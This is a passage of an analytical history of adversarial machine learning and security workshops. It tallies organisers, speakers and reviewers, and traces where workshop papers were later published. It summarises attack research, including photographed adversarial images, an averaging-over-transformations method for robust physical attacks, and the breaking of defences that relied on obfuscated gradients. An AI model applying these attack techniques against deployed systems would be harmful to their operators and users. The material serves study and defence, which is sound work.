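| Workshop | Confirmed | Unclassified | Estimate, narrow | Estimate, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2017 | 0 of 6 | 6 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
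| NeurIPS 2018 | 0 of 5 | 4 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| ICLR 2020 | 0 of 5 | 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| ICLR 2021 | 0 of 7 | 7 | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| ICML 2021 | 0 of 12 | 11 | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| AdvML-Frontiers 2022 | 1 of 7 | 5 | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| AdvML-Frontiers 2023 | – | – | – | – |
| Secure and Trustworthy LLMs, ICLR 2024 | 0 of 8 | 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| AdvML-Frontiers 2024 | 1 of 10 | 8 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
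| Red Teaming GenAI, NeurIPS 2024 | 0 of 8 | 8 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Building Trust in LLMs, ICLR 2025 | 0 of 7 | 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Steinhardt and colleagues list six people for 2017. The narrow estimate includes two of them, Papernot and Dawn Song. The broad estimate adds Bo Li and Chang Liu, who were then working with Song at Berkeley. That work arguably meets the narrow definition too, which would raise the narrow estimate to four of the six. For 2020, ICLR lists Papernot, Tramèr, Carmela Troncoso, Nicholas Carlini and Shibani Santurkar, and the estimate includes all but Santurkar.

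Kathrin Grosse, who helped run AdvML-Frontiers in 2022 and 2024, is the only security researcher confirmed as an organiser. She did her doctoral research at CISPA and had moved to the University of Cagliari by 2022. The documents are enough to rule out only a few people as security researchers, including her colleague Pin-Yu Chen. Chen's biography in IJCAI's *The Trustworthy AI Workshop* mentions more than 50 papers on trustworthy machine learning, at AI and machine learning conferences.

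By the narrow estimate, security researchers held 9 of 16 organising places up to 2020 and 3 of 59 afterwards. By the broad estimate, they held 11 of 16 and then 8 of 59. Their share fell sharply by both estimates.

The early figure is entirely estimated, because none of the 16 places has a confirmed security researcher. The estimates also rely on reputation, which favours established people, so they may miss junior security researchers in the later teams. Yuguang Yao and Yihua Zhang, for example, answered questions about the website and submissions for AdvML-Frontiers in 2022 and were full organisers by 2024. Even so, security researchers would have to hold about 31 of the 54 unclassified places for the later share to match the earlier one, which seems very unlikely.

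A better reason for caution is that the early majority consisted of only six people, who filled nine places. Papernot filled three of them and Tramèr two, and neither organised any later workshop in the table. The fall may therefore reflect how a small group chose to spend their time, more than a general loss of interest among security researchers.

The change was also slightly more gradual than the totals suggest. Song and Li were still among the seven organisers of the ICLR workshop in May 2021. At the ICML workshop two months later, Li was the only one of 12 organisers with a strong claim to belong to both fields, though the workshop's description still listed computer security among the communities it was meant to bring together.

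The workshops on language models continue the later pattern. ICLR lists eight organisers for the 2024 workshop on secure language models, including several known for language processing, such as Yulia Tsvetkov and Nanyun Peng. The broad estimate includes Ting Wang and Chaowei Xiao, who have worked on attacks for both audiences. ICLR (2025) lists seven organisers for *Building Trust in LLMs*, three of them from the software company Adobe. None is well enough known for security research to be included in either estimate, but the workshop had a broader theme than the others, so one would expect fewer security researchers.

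### Invited speakers

| Workshop | Confirmed | Unclassified | Estimate, narrow | Estimate, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2017 | 0 of 7 | 6 | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| NeurIPS 2018 | 0 of 5 | 4 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| ICLR 2020 | 0 of 4 | 3 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| ICLR 2021 | 0 of 9 | 7 | 2 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| ICML 2021 | 0 of 11 | 10 | 1 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| AdvML-Frontiers 2022 | 0 of 8 | 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
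| AdvML-Frontiers 2023 | 1 of 8 | 0 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Secure and Trustworthy LLMs, ICLR 2024 | 0 of 6 | 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| AdvML-Frontiers 2024 | 0 of 3 | 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Red Teaming GenAI, NeurIPS 2024 | 0 of 7 | 7 | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Building Trust in LLMs, ICLR 2025 | 0 of 7 | 7 | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

By both estimates, security researchers were a minority of invited speakers at every workshop. The narrow estimate is 2 of 16 speakers (13%) up to 2020 and 8 of 59 (14%) afterwards. The broad estimate is 3 of 16 (19%) and 12 of 59 (20%). With so few early speakers, one more or one fewer security researcher would change either early percentage by about six points, so the close match between the periods is partly luck. But there is no sign of a fall like the one among organisers.

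None of the seven invited speakers at the 2017 workshop was known mainly as a computer security researcher, which is perhaps the most surprising result, since that workshop set out to join the two fields. The speakers included Goodfellow, Chaudhuri and Ludwig Schmidt from machine learning, Clark Barrett from formal verification, and Allan Dafoe, who spoke on international security. Alan Qi described uses of AI in security at the Chinese payments company Ant Financial. Practical security work reached the programme through contributed talks, which authors had to apply to give. One was about intrusion detection in Microsoft's cloud, and another was about recognising domain names that malware generates automatically.

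In 2020 Lujo Bauer was the only security researcher among the four invited speakers, and he spoke about whether adversarial examples still work under real-world constraints. Two of the others, Timnit Gebru and Seeta Peña Gangadharan, spoke about how researchers collect data on society and when to refuse a technical framing of a problem. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who worked in Microsoft's cloud security division, moderated the live panel but was not an invited speaker.

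The 2021 ICLR workshop had one of the largest groups of security researchers, with Alina Oprea and David Wagner in the narrow estimate and Ben Zhao added in the broad one. Wagner also gave a talk on computer security and language models at IEEE's *7th Deep Learning Security* (2024). The share was similar at ICML in 2022, where Jha, Atul Prakash and Battista Biggio were three of the eight keynote speakers, although only one of the seven organisers came from security.

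The seven invited speakers at *Red Teaming GenAI*, a NeurIPS workshop, included one well-known security researcher, Vitaly Shmatikov. Reza Shokri, known for research on what models leak about their training data, was one of seven at *Building Trust in LLMs*.

The ICML 2021 schedule does not identify the invited speakers, so they have to be inferred. It is reasonable to count the 11 people who had half-hour slots, since the others had about five minutes and ten of the 11 also sat on one of two panels (ICML, *Discussion Panel #1*, 2021; ICML, *Discussion Panel*, 2021). The workshop's ICML page listed ten planned invited talks. Tramèr had one of the short slots, so he is not counted as an invited speaker.

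The known keynote speakers at AdvML-Frontiers 2024 are Eleni Triantafillou, Alvaro Velasquez and Cornelia Caragea, but there were probably more. The six speakers listed for the language model workshop that spring come from an announcement in which ICLR (2024) promised further names. A full programme could change both rows.

### Programme committees

A workshop's programme committee influences which papers are accepted more directly than its organisers and speakers do. Three of the workshops published lists of their committee members.

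| Committee | Members | At a security institute | On an earlier committee in this table | Estimated security researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | 34 | 1 | – | 15 |
| ICLR 2020 | 41 | 2 | 13 | 18 |
| AdvML-Frontiers 2022 | 44 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The "security institute" column counts only people at CISPA, who were Grosse in 2018 and Grosse and Yang Zhang in 2020. This is a very low minimum for the number of security researchers, because most members gave only a university or company. For example, David Evans, who spoke for the security side at the 2017 Palo Alto meeting, is listed in 2018 only under the University of Virginia.

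The last column covers people who probably meet the narrow definition, based on the same kind of judgement as the other estimates. It is less reliable because many reviewers were students at the time. It includes Evans and Carlini in 2018, Seda Gürses and Mahmood Sharif in 2020, and Eugene Bagdasaryan in 2022. On this estimate, security researchers made up 44% of the committee in 2018 and 2020, and 9% in 2022. Misclassifying three or four people in any year would not change the pattern, which is similar to that among organisers.

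Reviewer turnover can be counted without judging anyone's field. Thirteen of the 41 reviewers in 2020 had also reviewed in 2018, and at least six more had papers at the 2018 workshop, including Bogdan Kulynych and Sven Gowal. A small community was evidently forming, whose members presented one year and reviewed another. But only two of the 44 reviewers in 2022, Yigitcan Kaya and Maksym Andriushchenko, had reviewed in 2018 or 2020.

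Much of this happened because organisers recruit reviewers they know. In 2022, 11 of the 44 reviewers were at the same university or company as one of the organisers, including three at Michigan State with Sijia Liu and three at IBM with Chen. When security researchers stop organising, their colleagues and students will probably stop reviewing too. The committees are therefore not fully independent evidence of a wider withdrawal from these workshops.

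Chen, Grosse and Eric Wong had reviewed for the earlier workshops and became organisers in 2022, but most of their fellow reviewers did not join them.

### People who belong to both fields

Any count of security researchers depends on how they are defined, because some of the most active people had moved between security and machine learning throughout their careers. Carlini, for example, did his doctorate in computer security at Berkeley, but both the 2018 committee list and the 2020 organisers' page give his employer as Google Brain, a machine learning laboratory. He meets the narrow definition because of his training, but would not meet it based on his job alone. The same is true of Papernot, who was also at Google Brain.

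Song's background is in computer security, and the estimates count her as a security researcher throughout. By 2021, however, she had also co-written a workshop paper on moral scenarios for reinforcement learning agents, which has little to do with security in the usual sense. Defining security researchers by their doctorate or group misses changes like this in what they work on.

Li affects the totals most, with four places as an organiser and one as an announced speaker on secure language models in 2024. All five count only in the broad estimate. She holds three of the eight later organising places under the broad definition, so including her in the narrow estimate would raise its later total from 3 to 6.

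Biggio is difficult to classify for a different reason. He has studied attacks on learning systems for most of his career, and in 2025 he gave a keynote at the security conference RAID. But he works in a department of electrical and electronic engineering at Cagliari, and his 2012 paper on poisoning appeared at ICML and won its Test of Time award ten years later, so he could also be counted as a machine learning researcher. The narrow estimate excludes him from the security researchers who spoke in 2022, and many of his colleagues would probably object.

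These cases suggest that the count will become less meaningful over time. In 2017 it was fairly easy to tell which field most people had come from. A student who has since trained with Song, Li or Biggio may have published in both fields from the start, so assigning them to one would be arbitrary. This could explain some of the apparent decline in security researchers among organisers, but the broad estimate, which partly allows for it, still falls from 69% to 14%.

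### What a list of names leaves out

Counting organisers gives every name equal weight, although they rarely do equal work. Papernot and Tramèr, as chair and co-chair in 2018 and 2020, presumably had more say than the other three organisers. The ICML workshop in 2021 had 12 organisers, any one of whom may have written most of the proposal or contributed only a name.

Security researchers' influence can also show in what the organisers asked for. In the 2020 call, the organisers invited attacks on systems in use and said reviewers would pay special attention to the threat model and the reasons for it. Both requests are typical of security research and, unlike Bauer's one talk, they reached everyone who submitted a paper. By this standard, security researchers had a good deal of influence on the workshop, although they gave only a quarter of the invited talks.

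Some people were both organisers and speakers. Henry Liu was an organiser and had a half-hour talk at ICML in 2021, and ICLR announced Xiao in both roles in 2024. The tables count each of them once per role.

The lists also contain mistakes. The AdvML-Frontiers page for 2023 lists Hobson at the University of Western Australia, but the biography directly below places her at IBM Research. The university was probably left over from the previous year's page, where it was the affiliation of another speaker, Ajmal Mian. For the 2024 language model workshop, the organisers' page has seven names and ICLR's official list has eight, and the count uses the official list.

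The tables cover 11 of the 24 workshops held so far. They omit the 2019 ICML security workshop, which would belong to the early period, and both 2023 workshops on backdoors. They also omit a 2022 ICML workshop for the machine learning and cybersecurity communities, because it was mainly about using machine learning for security. It included a talk called "Cyber 101 for Data Scientists and Mathematicians", and O'Reilly gave a keynote there a year before she spoke at AdvML-Frontiers. Some security researchers who were missing from the adversarial workshops may have gone to workshops like this one instead.

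## What did the workshops accept that main tracks rejected?

Nobody can compile a complete list of workshop papers that main tracks rejected, because NeurIPS and ICML keep most of their rejections private. The clearest example is a paper on photographed adversarial examples, which ICLR's former workshop track accepted in 2017 after the main track had rejected it. It became one of the best-known papers in the subject. The themed workshops seem to have relied less on rejected papers. At least 13 of the 27 new papers at the 2018 NeurIPS workshop also appeared at a peer-reviewed conference, and five of those were already under review at ICLR when the workshop accepted them. The papers that depended most on workshops were about law, politics and datasets, and may never have been submitted to a main track.

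### What public records can establish

A workshop's list of accepted papers doesn't show whether a main track had already rejected a paper, was still reviewing it, or had never received it. Only in the first case could the workshop have given a rejected paper a venue, and rejections are the hardest part of a paper's history to document.

ICLR is the most open of the three conferences about reviewing. It reviews papers on OpenReview, a website where anyone can read the reviews, and in 2017 it told authors that the site would keep the reviews and comments even for rejected papers.

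A workshop paper could also have been rejected by one main track and still be under review at another. In 2018 NeurIPS announced its decisions in early September. ICLR's deadline was 27 September and the security workshop's was 26 October, so an author whom NeurIPS had turned down could send the same paper to both. When the workshop met on 7 December, ICLR had not yet announced its decisions. The NeurIPS rejection would probably never become public.

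### ICLR's workshop track

In 2016 ICLR described its workshop track as a place for late-breaking developments, in the tradition of the Snowbird Learning Workshop, an older and more informal meeting. Authors submitted abstracts of two or three pages, and ICLR gave them a light review. ICLR also invited some papers that its main track had rejected.

The organisers of ICLR's 2017 workshop track wrote that it would "favor highly innovative, but possibly not fully validated, submissions", and that they would invite rejected papers that stood out for originality. Anyone else could submit an abstract of up to three pages after the main-track decisions. ICLR allowed workshop papers to be published elsewhere later. In 2018 it specified that invited papers needed no further review.

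The numbers in the first three rows below come from Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2017 Venue Overview* and *ICLR 2018 Venue Overview*, which compile the decisions on OpenReview. The percentages are calculated from those numbers.

| Decision on main-track submissions | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 198 | 337 |
| Invited to the workshop track | 47 | 90 |
| Rejected outright | 245 | 496 |
| Invited, as a share of all papers declined | 16% | 15% |

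ICLR therefore offered a second chance to about one in six of the papers it declined. The total number of submissions, which doesn't affect this estimate, is less certain. Paper Copilot counts 1,013 for 2018, including 60 withdrawals, while the blogger prlz77 reports an official figure of 935 in *An early overview of ICLR2018 (part 3)*.

In their opening slides for the 2017 conference, ICLR's organisers described the 39% acceptance rate as high and said the goal was to "reduce false negatives", meaning to reject fewer good papers by mistake (ICLR, 2017). According to Paper Copilot, exactly half of that year's submissions were either accepted to the main track or invited to the workshop track.

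Attacks on models were well represented. In the computer science bibliography dblp, *5th ICLR 2017* (2017) lists about 110 workshop-track papers, nine with titles about adversarial examples. The nine include three on attacking programs trained by reinforcement learning, one on image segmentation and one by Hendrycks and Gimpel on detecting altered images. There were only 47 invitations, so fewer than half of the 110 papers can have been invited, and the list doesn't distinguish those from fresh abstracts.

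The following year's list, dblp's *6th ICLR 2018* (2018), has at least six such papers and two more on classifying malware. Pin-Yu Chen, who was later involved in AdvML-Frontiers, co-wrote two of the six. Both tested ideas that ICLR's main track published that year. One used a different measure of the size of a change to attack a defence by Madry and colleagues, and the other questioned a statistical method for spotting adversarial examples. A short track suits this kind of work because an attack on a single published defence may need only a few pages, and a main-track reviewer could easily consider it too slight.

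ICLR's chairs used to send out workshop invitations for rejected papers. After the conference moved to themed workshops in 2019, an author with a rejected paper had to find a suitable workshop and apply to it.

### "Adversarial examples in the physical world"

*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, is the best-known adversarial paper in the ICLR 2017 workshop track. One version carries the heading "Under review as a conference paper at ICLR 2017", but dblp lists the paper in the workshop track. The likeliest explanation is that ICLR invited it to that track, although the authors could also have withdrawn it and submitted a short version themselves.

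Most earlier attacks on image classifiers assumed that the attacker could feed an altered file straight into the model. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether an attack would still work if the model received the altered image only through a camera. They printed normal and altered pictures, photographed them with a phone, cropped the photographs and gave them to Inception, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection.

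"Adversarial examples in the physical world" measured how often photography spoiled an attack using the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the model classifies correctly after they are transformed. If 100 altered files fool the model and it gets 30 of their photographs right, the destruction rate is 30%. With the simplest attack tested, which changes every pixel once by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, the model's top answer was wrong for about two thirds of the photographs. Attacks that adjusted the pixels in many small steps fooled the model more often on the original files but less often on photographs, apparently because the camera wiped out their subtler changes.

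A reviewer looking for a new method would have found little in the paper. Its iterative attack was a simple extension of an existing one, and it offered neither a defence nor a theory. It was more impressive as security research, because it removed an assumption that had made attacks on cameras look impractical. Machine learning reviewers may have overlooked this because they judged the paper by the standards of their own field.

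There are two reasons to be careful about that conclusion. In the same year, ICLR's main track accepted another paper on training large networks with adversarial examples by the same three authors, so the subject itself was not a barrier to acceptance. The authors were not held back by being unknown either, because submissions in 2017 were not anonymous and Goodfellow was already prominent.

The paper was still noticed quickly. Krakovna (2017), in *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, began her account of attacks with printed and photographed images, then covered image segmentation and sabotaging neural networks. The workshop track had at least one paper on each of these topics. This is only one reader's selection, but it suggests that someone interested in security would have missed a good deal by reading only the main-track papers.

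The 2017 paper's reputation lasted. In *Three Paper Thursday*, on a blog run by security researchers, Shepherd called it "seminal". By 2023 there were enough physical attacks for Wang, Liu and colleagues to survey them in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, which has the same main title as the 2017 paper.

The workshop track's contribution to this is doubtful. Kurakin and colleagues had posted the paper online in July 2016, nearly four months before ICLR's deadline. The track gave it an official venue and a place at the conference in Toulon, but its authors' names would probably have drawn readers anyway.

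### Where the 2018 workshop papers went

The NeurIPS 2018 security workshop is the best to trace because NeurIPS lists its 27 research papers separately from the three encore papers. The table below is an original tally that counts a later version as the same paper if the authors and the main result match, even if the title changed. It includes only later versions that could be identified with confidence, so papers marked "untraced" may still have been published.

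| Later venue | Number | Papers, by workshop title |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2019, main track | 5 | Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST; A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness; Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks; Rigorous Agent Evaluation; On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions |
| ICML 2019, main track | 3 | Sever; Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints; Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning |
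| Computer vision conferences, 2019 | 3 | Decoupling Direction and Norm (CVPR); On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation (ICCV); Towards Hiding Adversarial Examples from Network Interpretation (ICCV) |
| General AI conference, 2019 | 1 | The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning (AAAI) |
| Security conference, 2019 | 1 | PassGAN (ACNS) |
| Security workshop, 2019 | 1 | Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems (Deep Learning and Security Workshop) |
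| Untraced | 13 | Evading classifiers in discrete domains; Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors; A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech; Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing; Law and Adversarial Machine Learning; How the Softmax Output is Misleading; Unknown Family Detection; Verification of deep probabilistic models; Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks; EMBER; DARCCC; Attend and Attack; Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem |

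The workshop accepted the five ICLR papers while ICLR was still deciding on them. They had been submitted to ICLR a month before the workshop's deadline. NeurIPS may have rejected some of them earlier that autumn, but there is no public evidence either way.

ICML's 2019 deadline fell in January, shortly after ICLR's decisions. ICLR may therefore have rejected the three papers that ICML published, or their authors may have preferred ICML. Even if ICLR did reject them, the workshop had already chosen them by then. At most, this would show that the workshop's reviewers saw something in the papers that ICLR's reviewers did not.

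The five acceptances are hard to compare with ICLR's usual rate without knowing how many of the 27 workshop papers were submitted there. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2019 Statistics* gives 502 acceptances from 1,579 submissions, or 32%. At that rate, about 16 submissions would be expected to produce five acceptances. Five would be an unusually good result from eight submissions and a poor one from all 27.

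The trace also gives a rough idea of which field the papers ended up in. Twelve of the 14 traced papers went to conferences on machine learning, vision or AI, and two went to security meetings. None went to the four leading security venues, although the workshop's reviewers included many security researchers. PassGAN, a method for guessing passwords, appeared at ACNS, a smaller conference on cryptography and network security. The one clear link to a leading security venue is a paper on watermarking neural networks, which USENIX Security had published before it appeared in the workshop's encore track.

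Some of the untraced papers were influential without a later conference version. EMBER, for example, became a standard dataset for research on malware detection. Two others are short critiques of adversarial logit pairing, a proposed defence. Their arguments were already complete, so there was little reason to expand them.

### Papers under review in two places

The non-archival rule made it easy for authors to show a paper at a workshop before a main track had decided on it. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) is marked as under review for ICLR 2018 in its October 2017 version. The NIPS 2017 programme lists a contributed demonstration of the same work at the December security workshop (Ilyas, Athalye and colleagues, 2017). ICML published the paper the following summer (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018).

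ICML wouldn't have taken a paper that ICLR had already published, so either ICLR declined it or the authors withdrew it. The workshop had accepted the paper before knowing the outcome, so it wasn't accepting a rejected paper, but its organisers seem to have recognised a good one early.

This work builds on the photographs of Kurakin and colleagues. A printed image may fool a classifier from straight ahead but fail when the camera moves, because viewpoint, lighting and camera noise all change the model's input. Athalye and colleagues account for these changes by searching for one altered image x′ that works on average over a chosen set of random transformations t. Their method maximises the expected value of log P(y | t(x′)), where y is the wrong answer the attacker wants, while limiting how different x′ looks from the original.

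The attacker picks a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change in brightness, and works out which pixel changes would push the transformed image towards y. The attacker then makes a small adjustment and repeats the process with a new transformation. After many rounds, the remaining changes are those that work under most conditions. The method also works on the surface pattern of a solid object, and the team demonstrated three-dimensional objects that fooled a classifier from different angles. ICML's reviewers therefore had a new algorithm to judge as well as a striking demonstration, whereas the photograph paper had offered the 2017 ICLR reviewers little in the way of a new algorithm.

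Later workshops have similar examples. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, a paper on certified defences, was at the ICLR workshop in April 2020 and in ICML's main track that summer. *Make Some Noise* and *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* were both at AdvML-Frontiers in 2022 and in the NeurIPS main track later that year. The NeurIPS deadline that May was a few days before the workshop's, so the authors probably submitted the same work to both. The workshop offered papers like these feedback and an early audience during the slower main-track review.

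### Law, politics and datasets

The workshops were more distinctive when they accepted papers that a main track had no obvious way to judge. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), for example, examined how American law on computer crime, copyright and compensation for harm would deal with each of several attacks from the technical literature. Its four authors came from Microsoft's cloud security division, Harvard Law School and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

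The authors argued that legal liability depends on the kind of attack. Stealing a copy of a model by sending it many queries raises different questions from putting an altered sticker on a road sign, even if researchers treat both as adversarial machine learning. They wanted developers to design systems that keep enough evidence for an investigation, and to publish clear benchmarks of attacks and defences, which could help a court decide whether a company had taken reasonable care. The paper has no experiment or theorem, but the organisers gave it one of the workshop's five contributed talks, straight after danah boyd's keynote on social approaches to security.

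Two of the same authors, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and Kendra Albert, wrote *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* in 2020 with Jonathon Penney and Bruce Schneier. They argued that defending a model is not always good for the public. If a government uses face recognition to identify protesters, adversarial examples may protect them, and a defence against those examples strengthens the government. In their view, robustness research therefore involves choosing whose interests to protect. They looked to efforts to restrain the commercial spyware industry for ideas about limiting abuse.

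The paper disputed an assumption behind nearly every other paper at the workshop, that making a model more robust is an improvement. A technical reviewer could reasonably have asked how to test the argument. But the organisers had invited such work. They wanted submissions that treated a model's owner as the adversary, and applications of adversarial methods that protect people from unethical systems.

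EMBER is a malware dataset from Endgame, a security company. Image researchers had large public datasets, but malware researchers often could not share theirs, partly because harmless programs are usually under copyright and harmful ones are dangerous to distribute. Hyrum Anderson and Phil Roth avoided these problems by publishing features extracted from 1.1 million Windows program files instead of the files themselves. The training set covered 300,000 malicious files, 300,000 harmless ones and 300,000 without labels, and the test set covered 100,000 malicious and 100,000 harmless files.

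They also trained a fairly ordinary model based on decision trees, which beat a recent neural network that read the raw files. That result was useful to anyone building a malware detector, but it favoured an old method over a new one and would have been hard to get accepted at a deep learning conference. The workshop's organisers had said they particularly welcomed new datasets.

None of this proves that a main track had rejected any of the three papers. Their authors could have seen what NeurIPS or ICLR usually published and decided not to submit. If so, the main tracks' standards still influenced which papers they received, but records of their decisions would not show it.

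### Preliminary ideas

Two workshops deliberately invited unfinished work. The reason given in the official abstract of the 2020 ICLR workshop was that preliminary ideas could be more effective in starting new lines of research.

The workshop's ICLR page gives examples of what the organizers hoped for. One was a classifier that remembers earlier queries. An attacker who can't see inside a model often has to send it thousands of nearly identical images, and a defender who notices the pattern could block them. Another example was a classifier that answers "don't know", or narrows the choice to a cat or a dog, when it can't be sure. Neither idea requires making one model robust against every possible input.

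The 16 accepted papers were more conventional than the invitation. Judging by titles, 13 were technical papers on robustness, attacks or privacy, two were about fairness and one was the political analysis by Albert and colleagues. Several dealt with certified defences, and no title mentions a classifier that remembers queries. The organisers could invite unusual ideas, but they had to choose from what researchers submitted, and most researchers were working on the standard problems.

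The workshop was more open to school students than the main tracks were. *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* had a single author, at Viewpoint School, a secondary school in California, and a paper on ensembles had a first author from MIT PRIMES, a research programme for school students. Both had 20-minute slots, the same as papers from Microsoft and Stanford. School students sometimes publish in main tracks, but a four-page workshop paper is a much more realistic start.

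AdvML-Frontiers made a similar offer at ICML in 2022. For its Blue Sky track, the organisers invited short papers on visionary ideas and long-term challenges, and promised not to hold them to "result-oriented standards". They accepted seven papers. *Putting Adversarial Machine Learning to the Test*, on how to model threats to AI systems, and *Learner Knowledge Levels in Adversarial Machine Learning* fit the description well.

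Three of the seven papers fit less well. They share an author, Arip Asadulaev, and their titles, including *Easy Batch Normalization*, sound like those of short papers on ordinary technical methods. With so few papers, it is hard to tell whether the organisers interpreted "visionary" generously or received too few speculative submissions to be selective. Either way, the track seems to have produced at most a handful of the papers it was meant for.

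The main conferences have since added tracks for some of this work. NeurIPS opened a datasets and benchmarks track in 2021, which would have suited EMBER. ICML introduced a position paper track in 2024 and NeurIPS followed in 2025, so an argument like the one about politics can now be reviewed at the main conference as a position paper. Workshops still take shorter and less developed versions of such work, but they are no longer almost the only option at these conferences.

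### Rescue or a lower bar?

Main-track decisions are inconsistent enough to reject some good papers every year, which is part of the argument that workshops rescued undervalued work. ICLR 2019 accepted a paper with an average score of 3.6 and rejected one with 7.0, according to Paper Copilot. According to prlz77, ICLR 2018 accepted a paper that three reviewers had scored 4, 4 and 5 because the senior reviewer didn't think their concerns about simplicity and novelty were strong enough to reject it. In 2021, NeurIPS tested its own consistency by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 23% of them.

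There is little evidence that reviewers systematically undervalued security work, rather than making random mistakes. Adversarial examples were among the most successful topics at ICLR 2018, according to prlz77. Researchers could expect reviewers to know the subject and take it seriously, at least for papers about methods. Reviewers may have been harder on demonstrations and critiques, as the history of the photograph paper suggests, but one famous case doesn't show how often this happened.

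There is better evidence that workshops had lower standards than main tracks. Most had short page limits and quick reviews, and some said that weak results were acceptable. Measuring how much lower the standards were would require knowing how many papers each workshop rejected, but the lists for 2018, 2020 and 2022 include only accepted papers.

The later history of the 2018 papers suggests that the workshop's standard for acceptance was not very low. At least 48% of them reached a peer-reviewed conference, compared with ICLR's 32% acceptance rate. This comparison favors the workshop, because an author can try several conferences in turn and the ICLR figure is for a single attempt. Still, ICLR accepted five of the workshop's papers within weeks, which probably would not have happened if the workshop had taken almost anything.

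Main-track review didn't guarantee sounder work either. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that had no formal proof but were said to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven of them relied on making gradients uninformative. The paper's attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, under each defence's original threat model. All nine had passed ICLR's main-track review, where reviewers had longer papers and more time than at any workshop. Those reviewers had what they needed to judge whether a defence was new and performed well in its own tests, but someone still had to try to break it. Short papers that tried to break defences were among those that workshops accepted most readily.

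## How did the early workshops treat attacks on images?

Altered images were the most common subject at the early workshops, accounting for about half of the papers at NeurIPS in 2018, a third at ICML in 2019 and somewhat more than half at ICLR in 2020. Some of the strongest work proved that no small change could fool a given model, and some showed that defences without such proofs were weaker than they looked. In 2020 the ICLR organisers asked authors to move beyond small changes to pixels, but most of the papers they accepted did not.

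### The share of papers about images

This count covers papers mainly about what happens when someone changes the image a model receives, including attacks, defences, proofs and ways of measuring robustness. It excludes papers on sound, text, malware, reinforcement learning, poisoned data, privacy and general theory. The count relies mostly on titles, so it includes papers on attacking or defending neural networks unless their titles indicate another kind of data. It probably includes a few papers that tested something else, although images were the usual test case at the time.

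| Workshop | Papers | About images | Including borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | 27 | 13 (48%) | 14 (52%) |
| ICML 2019 | 33 | 10 (30%) | 12 (36%) |
| ICLR 2020 | 16 | 9 (56%) | 10 (63%) |

The borderline cases include *Verification of deep probabilistic models* in 2018 and *Bounding Singular Values of Convolution Layers* in 2020, whose titles suggest image robustness but don't confirm it. Adding the three encore papers of 2018 would slightly lower that year's share, because none of them would count.

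The dip in 2019 probably came from the addition of privacy papers rather than a temporary fall in interest in images. That year's ICML workshop had privacy in its title, and six of the 33 posters were about it, including one on running a neural network on encrypted data. The 2018 organisers had sent such papers elsewhere. Without those six, the 2019 share would be 37%.

Work on more traditional security problems was most visible in the first two years. The 2017 workshop opened with a session on secure machine learning in practice, and both of its contributed talks were about protecting computer networks. The NeurIPS list for 2018 has three papers on malware and one on guessing passwords. None of the 49 titles from 2019 and 2020 mentions malware, intrusions or passwords.

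Methods developed for images don't transfer easily to programs or text. An attacker can brighten any pixel a little and still have a valid picture, but changing an arbitrary byte of a program may stop it from running. Kulynych and colleagues addressed a version of this difficulty in a 2018 workshop paper on evading classifiers whose inputs change only in whole steps, such as whether a word appears in an email.

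### Proving that small changes cannot matter

The 2017 workshop gave its award for best defence paper to *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017). Many earlier defences had been broken, so Wong and Kolter proposed a certified defence, whose guarantee also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. If an attacker may change each pixel by up to ε, each permitted image produces its own set of scores. Wong and Kolter call the collection of these sets the adversarial polytope. The original image is safe if the right class has the top score in every set. The polytope has a complicated shape, and methods that search it exactly were too slow for even medium-sized networks.

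The method encloses the set of possible scores in a larger convex shape (one without dents), which a computer can search much faster. If the right class has the highest score everywhere in the larger shape, it must also have the highest score everywhere in the original set. The larger shape also includes scores that no real image would produce, so the method can fail to certify a safe image, though it never certifies an unsafe one.

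The extra room comes from the network's individual units. A standard unit, called a ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the input a lies between a negative number ℓ and a positive number u. Wong and Kolter allow any output z that satisfies z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and z ≤ u(a − ℓ)/(u − ℓ). With ℓ = −1, u = 3 and a = 1, the real unit outputs exactly 1, while the relaxed one may output anything from 1 to 3 × 2/4 = 1.5.

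All these limits are straight lines, so finding the worst case becomes a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Solving it gives the smallest possible gap between the right class's score and a rival's. If that gap is positive for every rival, the image is certified.

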